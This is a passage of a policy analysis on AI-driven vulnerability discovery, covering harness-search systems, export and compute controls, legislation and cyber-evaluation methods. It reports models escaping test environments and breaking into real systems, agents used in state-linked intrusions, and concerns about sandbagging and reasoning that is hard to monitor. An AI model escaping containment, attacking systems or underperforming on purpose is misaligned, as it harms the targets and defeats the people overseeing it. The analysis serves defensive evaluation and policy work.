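Small defenders would also lose a lot without these models. A company can run one on its own machines and examine confidential code without sending it to anyone or applying for access. They are cheap too. Wang and colleagues put the typical cost of one EvoHunt audit at about $1.60 with GLM-5.1 and $0.50 to $0.80 with the two Qwen models, compared with about $2 with GPT-5.4.

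Attackers can also get around limits on hosted models by buying illicitly resold accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that attackers were getting anonymous access to premium models through professional intermediaries, and that some used automated systems to open accounts. Closing one account may therefore do little to hinder an attacker. Vetting whole organisations makes resale harder, because a reseller needs an organisation that can pass the checks and has something to lose, but it also makes a vetted organisation's login details more valuable to a thief.

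### Withholding or staging the harness

Researchers and the sites that host their code could withhold a harness, or share it with trusted defenders before publication. This would mainly stop people who can run a program but couldn't build it. The three groups that built the systems described earlier all published their methods, so an engineer can learn how each search works even without the code.

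The paper on AgentFlow describes the five parts of a harness that the search can change, the checks on each proposal and how a model diagnoses failures. This description removes much of a skilled team's uncertainty about whether the approach is worth trying, which code alone would not do. If the code were withheld, the team would still have to spend time on engineering and testing.

Wang and colleagues released research artifacts, benchmark materials and scoring records for EvoHunt so that others can verify and reproduce the results. They recommend reviewing playbooks, records of agents' work and reproduction scripts before release, to avoid publishing operational exploit details that are not already public. This separates describing a method from providing material ready to use against a particular program.

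Withholding a playbook would probably not delay attackers for long. Developing both EvoHunt playbooks took one month and roughly $1,400 in subscriptions, including less than $600 for the one from GLM-5.1. Those figures exclude the researchers' work and the preparation of more than a thousand test cases, which would be harder to repeat. A well-funded group could manage all of this, though the effort might deter a lone criminal.

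Ceka and colleagues put MetaVul's code online on 30 September 2026 and mention the release in their reproducibility statement. They also argue that defenders need faster ways to sort suspicious code because attackers already use AI. MetaVul only judges whether a function is vulnerable, so publishing it is less risky than publishing a system that writes exploits. But Ceka and colleagues say it could still make automated exploit generation more efficient.

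Secrecy would also make research less reliable. With AgentFlow's code, for example, outsiders could more easily run the missing comparison between the agent team it used on Chrome and a simpler one. Defenders who can't afford to design their own harness would lose access to a free one. But publication is hard to reverse, as the developer of ARTEX found after withdrawing it.

Staged release therefore makes most sense for finished harnesses that can carry out attacks with little further work. Giving maintainers a few weeks with such a system before publication could help them fix the vulnerabilities it finds. Delaying publication of a general method would achieve little, because other researchers may discover it independently.

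### Export rules on intrusion software

Export law is already meant to separate attack tools from research. About 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2013 they added intrusion software to its control lists. The term covers software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs.

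The lists control systems specially designed to create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software, but not the software itself. Members made this distinction partly so that researchers would not need a licence to carry an exploit across a border on a laptop. Early drafts of national rules still worried researchers, because explaining a flaw to a foreign software maker could count as exporting technology. After the United States proposed strict rules in 2015, companies and researchers objected so strongly that the government went back to negotiate changes.

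In 2017, members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident. The US Commerce Department's 2021 rules follow the same approach and also allow many exports of security tools without an individual licence. They are stricter for some governments and for exporters who know the tool will be used to break into systems without permission.

These export rules would probably not stop anyone from publishing a harness, because both the Wassenaar lists and US law generally exempt software and technology that are freely available to the public. A company that privately sells an attack system to a foreign government may need a licence, while a university that puts a similar system online usually does not. The exemption protects open research, but it also means the rules have the least effect on the tools that are easiest to obtain.

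The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted access to particular models after a jailbreak. The government can order the one supplier of a hosted model to act, but a harness copied to thousands of machines has no single supplier to order.

### Limits on computing power

Governments can restrict exports of advanced chips, and cloud companies can check who rents them. How much this would stop depends on the size of the model. If each parameter takes up b bytes, a model with P parameters needs at least

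memory = P × b

GLM-5.1 has 744 billion parameters, so at one byte each it needs 744 gigabytes of memory, or ten graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, not counting memory for the text the model is reading. Qwen3.6-27B needs 27 gigabytes and fits on one. An attacker without much money would have to rent hardware to run GLM-5.1, and a cloud company could refuse to provide it. The same attacker could run Qwen3.6-27B without renting hardware, but that model is much worse at finding flaws.

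A cloud company would find it difficult to spot an attacker's search for vulnerabilities among its customers' other work. An EvoHunt audit costs a dollar or two in computing, and the company usually has good reason not to inspect what its customers run. Some attackers also steal computing time from their victims.

A general limit on computing would hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders have to search all their code and repeat the search after every change. Limits on training, by contrast, slow the arrival of stronger models for everyone. According to Johnson, Amodei would accept limits on the computing power used for AI research, but prefers to pause training until safeguards are ready. Such limits could give defenders time to fix their code, but they would not affect harnesses built around existing models.

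### Watching accounts and enforcing the law

A company or government can respond to misuse instead of restricting tools. Model providers can look for suspicious patterns in customers' requests and close accounts. In September 2025 Anthropic's monitoring detected a group using Claude Code against around 30 organisations, but only after the attacks had begun. Anthropic concluded that the group worked for the Chinese state. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that agents carried out 80% to 90% of the operation.

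An AI provider sees only the part of an attack that uses its own models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a break-in at Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude. Each company could see only some of the requests, perhaps too few to recognise the whole operation. Sharing warnings would help, but more companies would then handle information about honest customers.

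Monitoring is useful even after an attacker's software has reached its victim, if that software still needs a hosted model. Google describes an Android program called PROMPTSPY that sends information about the phone's screen to Gemini and receives instructions in return. Google responded by disabling assets linked to the attackers. That kind of response doesn't work against an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines.

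The criminal law applies whichever model or harness an attacker chooses. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and the UK Computer Misuse Act of 1990 both prohibit unauthorised access to computers. The British act also covers making or supplying a tool with intent that it be used for such an offence. These laws place little burden on defenders who work on their own copies of a program, as EvoHunt's agents did. A researcher who tests somebody else's live service without permission faces a greater legal risk, even if she means well. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a later administration can change this policy.

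The main weakness of criminal law is enforcement. Police can arrest a careless criminal in a country that cooperates, but they can do little about a group working for its own government. Agents may also act in ways that nobody intended. Johnson reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped from test environments and in some cases broke into real systems. Axios reports that Anthropic had deliberately turned off the normal cyber safeguards for the tests in which its incidents occurred. Laws that depend on a person's intent are hard to apply to these cases, and vetting customers does not prevent incidents during a developer's own tests.

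### Delay, defend, detect, disrupt

Since no single limit is reliable, Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed in May 2026 to combine four layers:

- Delay slows the spread of dangerous cyber abilities, for instance through vetted access.
- Defend makes targets harder to attack.
- Detect identifies attacking agents.
- Disrupt stops those agents or imposes costs on the people behind them.

An invented example shows why an imperfect layer can still be worth having. Suppose that 1,000 attackers would like to break into hospitals. Delay stops 30% of them, better defences stop half of those who remain, detection stops 40% of the rest, and disruption stops 20% of those still active. The number who succeed is

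1,000 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 168

If open-weight models make the delay useless, the number of successful attackers rises by 43%, to 240. That is a serious loss, but the other layers still stop three-quarters of all attackers. The calculation is optimistic because it treats the layers as independent, whereas a skilled attacker is more likely than average to get through each one.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues give detection priority because defenders can't respond to an agent they haven't noticed. They make 12 recommendations, built around five mechanisms.

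| Mechanism | How it would work | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Agents that connect to critical infrastructure carry a credential that others can verify | Governments, standards bodies, AI companies and infrastructure owners |
| Automated triage of alerts | AI sorts and interprets warnings from a network | AI companies, defenders and researchers |
| Agent honeypots | Decoy systems attract attacking agents and record their behaviour | Existing honeypot operators, with money from governments and philanthropists |
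| A standard for alerts | Companies report malicious agents in a common format | Industry groups or standards bodies |
| Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange | A global body combines warnings from model providers, cloud companies and others | Governments, AI companies and research funders |

Nobody has yet shown that these proposed mechanisms work at scale against attacking agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that people know almost nothing about how to recognise such agents. They expect agents to vary their behaviour, spread an attack over several models and strike many sectors at once. Criminals also won't volunteer for an identifier, so identifiers would help only if nearly all legitimate agents had one and an agent without one stood out. Getting to that point would be expensive for infrastructure owners.

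Detection is still a sensible choice because it doesn't depend on which model or harness the attacker has. It would work against a team of agents built by hand, one designed by automated search, or a person with a stolen password. It helps least in organisations that have nobody to respond to an alert, including many small ones.

### The law in December 2026

The US Congress has three main proposals for regulating the most capable models, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the publication Transformer released in December 2026, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

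The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so the company would no longer decide alone on vetting and safeguards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models act against third parties in ways nobody intended, as happened over the summer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and open-weight models may improve considerably in that time.

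Amodei also wants legislation that would require risk assessment, testing and audits, place evaluators inside companies, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and create a way to control the pace of development. He rejects a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic now bears the commercial cost of its release pause alone. Rules that bind every American company would reduce the cost of such caution to Anthropic, so he has a business interest in them as well as a safety argument.

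The European Union's AI Act already sets binding duties for companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

The code lists cyber offence as one of four risks that providers of these models must always assess. This risk includes automatically discovering vulnerabilities, generating exploits and scaling attacks. If a provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. The code suggests measures such as filtering requests, giving vetted users access first and not publishing the weights at first. Providers must also protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents, within five days for a serious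 security breach.

These duties extend to sufficiently capable open-weight models, but they apply to the model's provider. Someone who downloads a model and searches for a better harness does not change its weights, so would probably not become a provider under the Act. The US proposals also concentrate on advanced models and their developers. If someone used the resulting team of agents to break into a hospital, computer-misuse law would apply, but neither the European rules nor the US proposals, as they stand, would require anyone to check the harness beforehand.

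## How to test a model when others will build the harness

The law does not require anyone to check a harness that an outsider builds, so a developer's tests before release have to allow for such harnesses. This is hard because a test measures a model with one harness and one budget, but the conclusion applies to the model wherever it runs. A developer may conclude that a model can't write working exploits, and a year later somebody may run it in a team of agents that did not exist when the tests were run. A dangerous model can look safe if evaluators put too little effort into elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do.

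Small choices in how a model is tested can change its score a lot. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on flaws in C and C++ programs. GPT-5 solved 7.7% of the tasks with minimal reasoning and 22.0% when it could reason at length. OpenAI's o4-mini solved only about 2%. It often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, but the test had no user. A harness that replied automatically would probably have raised its score.

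### What a larger budget does to a score

A budget can limit attempts, turns, hours or dollars. Attempts are the easiest to analyse. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 64% in 20 attempts and more than 99% in 100. An evaluator who tries once will therefore usually see the model fail at a task that a patient attacker could almost always get it to complete.

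Real attempts are not independent, partly because tasks differ. Suppose a model's average success rate of 5% comes from one task in 20 that it always solves and 19 it never solves. Its score after 20 attempts is still 5%. If it instead has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, 20 attempts raise its score to 44%. HPTSA, the hand-built team from 2024, shows the same effect. It succeeded in 18% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, it would have succeeded within five attempts 63% of the time, but it reached only 42%.

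One attempt can also affect the next. An agent that reads the record of its last failure may do better, so the formula can be too pessimistic as well. Against a live system, a failure may lock an account or alert a defender. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) calls such targets stateful and allows only one attempt at them. If the program runs on the attacker's private machine, the attacker can reset it and try again as often as the budget allows. A single attempt is a fair model of a spy who wants one ministry's files, but not of a criminal who can fail at one hospital and try another.

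Evaluators can avoid the assumption that all tasks are alike by running the agent several times on each one. If it succeeds in c of n runs, the estimated chance of at least one success in k runs is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 12 runs, 3 successes and k = 5, this is 1 − 126/792, or 84%. The evaluator then averages the results over all tasks. The runs all start afresh, however, so the measure still leaves out anything an agent could learn from its failures.

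Cost limits most evaluators to a few attempts per task. On *ExploitGym*, an attempt with GPT-5.5 cost $34.55 on average, so one attempt at each of the 898 tasks would cost about $31,000, and 20 attempts at each about $620,000. An attacker who needs an exploit for only one program could make 20 attempts for about $700.

### What the main tests measure

Four benchmarks cover different parts of the work between finding a flaw and using or fixing it.

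| Benchmark | What the agent must do | Flaws | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a flaw from a short description | Known | 1,507 |
| ExploitGym | Turn an input that triggers a flaw into a working exploit | Known | 898 |
| ZeroDayBench | Find and patch a flaw | New | 22 |
| BountyBench | Find, exploit and patch flaws, with results valued in bug-bounty dollars | Known | 40 |

In CyberGym's main test, the agent receives the code and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It must produce an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report. GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of the tasks with the description and 3.5% without it.

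The highest score that Wang and colleagues recorded was 22.0%, for GPT-5. Anthropic later reported 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 and, in April 2026, 83.1% for Mythos Preview, with one attempt per task. GPT-5 attempted a random sample of 300 tasks, whereas Mythos Preview attempted all 1,507. The website Tech Jacks Solutions warns against comparing their scores directly for this reason, but chance in the sampling could account for only about five percentage points. Most of the rise must come from better models, better harnesses or both.

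ExploitGym tests the stage of an attack that follows the one CyberGym tests. Its tasks cover ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel, and each attempt can last up to two hours. In results from May 2026, Mythos Preview had 157 successes and GPT-5.5 had 120, with standard defences switched off. Turning those defences on cut the success rates substantially, though not to zero.

The time limit probably lowered some scores too. Mythos Preview's failed attempts lasted about 112 minutes on average, so many must have run out of time. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after 14 minutes on average and solved only 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. A longer limit would not help a model that stops early, but a harness that made it continue might.

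Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on ExploitGym and at least as good as Mythos 5 across Anthropic's cyber tests. The May scores therefore no longer measure what the best models can do.

Galea Curmi and Wilde consider ZeroDayBench the closest to their own experiment, because a model cannot have read about the flaws in it. But it contains only 22 flaws, so its scores are imprecise. If an agent finds 11 of them, its true success rate could be from about 30% to 70%. A score of 50% on CyberGym would be accurate to within about three percentage points.

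### Flaws that the model has already read about

Contamination happens when a test's answers appear in a model's training data. It is a serious risk for security tests because developers train models on text from the internet, where CVE entries, advisories and fixes are public. A model that appears to discover a flaw may only be repeating published information about it.

Wang and colleagues checked CyberGym for this by comparing flaws disclosed before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end.

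| Model | Solved, disclosed before the cutoff | Solved, disclosed after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 2.4% | 2.8% |

Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were remembering the older ones. GPT-4.1's success rate fell by two-fifths, but it solved only eight of its 142 newer flaws, so the difference could be chance. The check was not very sensitive, since even a fall that large was not statistically significant. Results from models that solved few tasks are also weak evidence about one that solves 83%.

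Such a check also stops working once a model's knowledge cutoff is later than the newest flaws in the test set. The knowledge cutoff of Mythos 5.1 is June 2026. The newest flaw in the original CyberGym set dates from April 2025, and ExploitGym appeared in May 2026, so neither contains flaws from after the cutoff. Nor do EvoHunt's 371 held-out cases, although they were recent when Wang, Ng and colleagues chose them.

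Evaluators can keep adding new flaws, write their own, or use real flaws that nobody has disclosed. Galea Curmi and Wilde used undisclosed flaws with Conduit. But outsiders cannot repeat such a test until the flaws have fixes, and by then the next model's training data may describe them.

Software makers can also compare successive models on their own code. Pogorelec quotes Mozilla's Brian Grinstead, who said that Mythos 5.2 "roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1" when Mozilla scanned Firefox, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Memorized bug reports would not easily explain such a gain, but a different harness or a longer search could. Mozilla also works closely with Anthropic, and the quotation comes from coverage of the model's launch.

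Contamination makes a test overstate a model's ability to find new flaws, but the test can still measure the danger to unpatched systems. A hospital that has not installed an old fix is in as much danger from a model that learned the flaw from its training data as from one that finds it independently.

### Discoveries that count as failures

A test can also miss real discoveries. CyberGym gives no credit for an input that still crashes the program after the fix, because the input must have triggered something other than the chosen flaw. In the 2025 tests, agents produced 759 such inputs. Wang and colleagues ran them on the latest versions of the programs, and 35 still caused crashes. The crashes came from nine previously unknown flaws, which had existed for an average of at least 969 days. Some of the other inputs showed that the original fix was incomplete in 18 cases.

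The researchers then stopped assigning specific flaws and let agents look for any flaw in 431 open-source projects. GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, including four that both found. GPT-5 had also done better on the benchmark with the same reasoning setting, so the benchmark score seems to be somewhat informative about real searches, although two models are weak evidence.

ExploitGym similarly counts an exploit only if it runs code without permission and a second agent, after reading the record of the attempt, judges that it used the intended flaw. The judge rejects an exploit that relies on an easier flaw or copies a public exploit. That makes sense in a controlled comparison of exploit writing, but an attacker would use the easier flaw. A test of how dangerous a model is should report separate counts of the successes on chosen flaws and of everything else that proved real. The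 second count takes more work because people have to trace the cause of each unexpected crash.

### Letting the evaluator improve the agent

Wei and colleagues proposed in 2025 that evaluators should imitate an attacker who improves an agent before using it. They set a budget of eight hours on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, which cost less than $36. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, and received no outside help. They tried five kinds of improvement:

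- more attempts at each task
- more turns within an attempt
- new task instructions, which the model wrote after reading its last failure
- further training on the model's own successful runs
- a new workflow for the agent, which the same model designed

The test used 36 held-out tasks from a hacking competition for high school students. The original agent solved 58% of them per attempt. Rewriting the instructions worked best. It raised the success rate to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%, with only one extra call to the model after each failure.

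Training on just 33 successful runs also improved performance on the held-out tasks. Longer training made the model's answers less varied, so extra attempts helped less. The workflow search, which resembled later harness synthesis, produced better agents but progressed unevenly. The researchers attribute this to weak feedback, since the search received only the pass rate. AgentFlow's diagnoses later addressed that weakness.

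Part of the 40% gain arose because the improved agents could make several attempts per task, while the baseline had only one. The tasks were also easy, and Qwen2.5-Coder is old. Still, the experiment showed that testing a standard agent with a single attempt can badly understate what somebody could do with $36.

The systems of 2026 give evaluators stronger methods. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.4 without EvoHunt's playbook would have counted 4 exploits instead of 23. EvoHunt's procedure would also serve as a safety test, although it wasn't designed as one, because it keeps the development cases separate from the final ones. Without that separation, an evaluator could conclude that a model is more dangerous when the harness has only been fitted to the test cases.

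One objection to this kind of testing is that an evaluator who finds the best harness for attacking software has also built an attack tool. The evaluator can reduce that danger by publishing the scores and budgets without the finished harness. This would make the result harder for other evaluators to check, so at least one independent group should have access to the harness.

### How institutes and laboratories test

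Wei and colleagues compared how many attempts and turns earlier official tests allowed. When the British and American AI safety institutes (the latter is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they allowed up to ten attempts per task and up to 100 turns per attempt. In 2025 OpenAI counted a task as solved if o3 or o4-mini succeeded within 12 attempts, and Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30 attempts. None of these testers rewrote instructions after failures, trained the model further or searched for a better workflow.

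The UK's AI Security Institute now also tests models on cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where an agent must carry out a whole intrusion. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*, the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network without human help. The institute later tested Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges as well.

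Results on long exercises like this depend heavily on the harness. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of 32 steps right, it completes them all 19% of the time. A harness that corrects half of its mistakes raises the chance per step to 97.5% and the chance of finishing to 44%. Two evaluators with different harnesses could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same model, even if their results on single steps were almost the same.

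Laboratories also have to decide whether to test with safeguards. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 to measure what the model can do and the more restricted Fable 5.1 to measure what ordinary users would get. Its outside evaluators may also receive versions without harmlessness training. The choice of whether to use safeguards can determine the result. GPT-5.5's score on ExploitGym comes from runs with its safeguards off, and OpenAI's default filters blocked every attempt the model made with the standard instructions.

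Both results are useful for a hosted model. For an open-weight model, the unrestricted result matters far more, because the developer can't make users keep the filters.

ExploitGym chose harnesses less evenly. It ran Claude models in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex and Gemini in Google's own tool, so each of these had a harness from its own developer. The open-weight GLM-5.1 ran in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models, and solved four tasks. Another harness might have suited it better. This is a weakness in the test because, of the models in the group, GLM-5.1 is the one outsiders can most freely run as they like.

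Developers also change which tests they use. In June, Anthropic's launch material for Fable 5 included CyberGym. Its tests for Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September included ExploitBench and ExploitGym but not CyberGym, probably because CyberGym had become too easy. Replacing an easy test makes sense, but it breaks the series of scores that would show how fast models improve.

Test results for an early version of a model should not be treated as results for the final version, even if both have the same name. Epoch AI found that some people had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, but that the version Project Glasswing's partners received in April was much stronger.

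Any test also assumes that the model is doing its best. Anthropic's monitoring found no sign that Mythos 5.1 was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. But the model was among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Evaluators also need strongly isolated test environments, because test environments have failed to contain agents before.

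### What better tests would include

The most useful change would be to test every model with several harnesses. A plain loop shows what a beginner could get from the model, the developer's own tool shows what a typical customer could get, and an automatically designed team comes closer to showing what a determined attacker could get. In both the experiment on Conduit and the use of reminders in ExploitBench, the same change helped one model and hindered another, so a single shared harness does not test all models equally well.

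Evaluators should report each score with the budget used to reach it. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the numbers of attempts and turns until the score stops improving, and publishing evidence that it has. For tests as expensive as ExploitGym, an evaluator could do this on a random sample of tasks. A budget in dollars should also be dated, because the number of attempts a dollar buys can change. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 equals or beats Fable 5 on coding tests at about half the cost per task. If the same held for a security task with a 5% chance of success per attempt, money that used to buy ten attempts and a 40% chance of at least one success would now buy 20 attempts and a 64% chance.

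No evaluator can try every harness that outsiders will build, so the verdict needs a margin for later improvement. Suppose a developer would restrict any model that can exploit 20% of a set of flaws, and a model exploits 8% in a plain harness. In the EvoHunt tests, a playbook multiplied the number of exploits by 1.7 for GLM-5.1 and by nearly six for GPT-5.4. The smaller gain would raise this model's score to about 14%, still below the 20% threshold, while the larger would raise it to almost 48%. The evaluator can justify a smaller margin by working harder on elicitation first. If the margin is too large, defenders lose access to a model they could have used safely.

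Retesting after release can correct a margin that was too small. A new harness that clearly beats the one in the original test would be a good reason to retest. If the result is bad, the developer of a hosted model can tighten the filters or restrict access, but the developer of an open-weight model can only warn defenders and so needs a larger margin before release.

Finally, a test should also measure defensive work, since a model that finds flaws far better than it fixes them will add to the maintainers' backlog. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests whether agents can find a flaw, prove it and write a patch, and covers 920 flaws in 139 projects. Checking the patches is the difficult part, because a patch can remove the flaw by removing a whole feature. Each project therefore needs tests that cover what the program is supposed to do.

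In June, Endor Labs tested how well Fable 5 repairs vulnerabilities when run in Claude Code. The model's changes passed the functional tests in 59.8% of cases but the security tests in only 19.0%. Endor Labs sells security products, and Fable 5's strict filters may have interfered with some of the work. An evaluator could run Mythos 5 in the same harness to find out how much of the weakness came from the filters and how much from the model.
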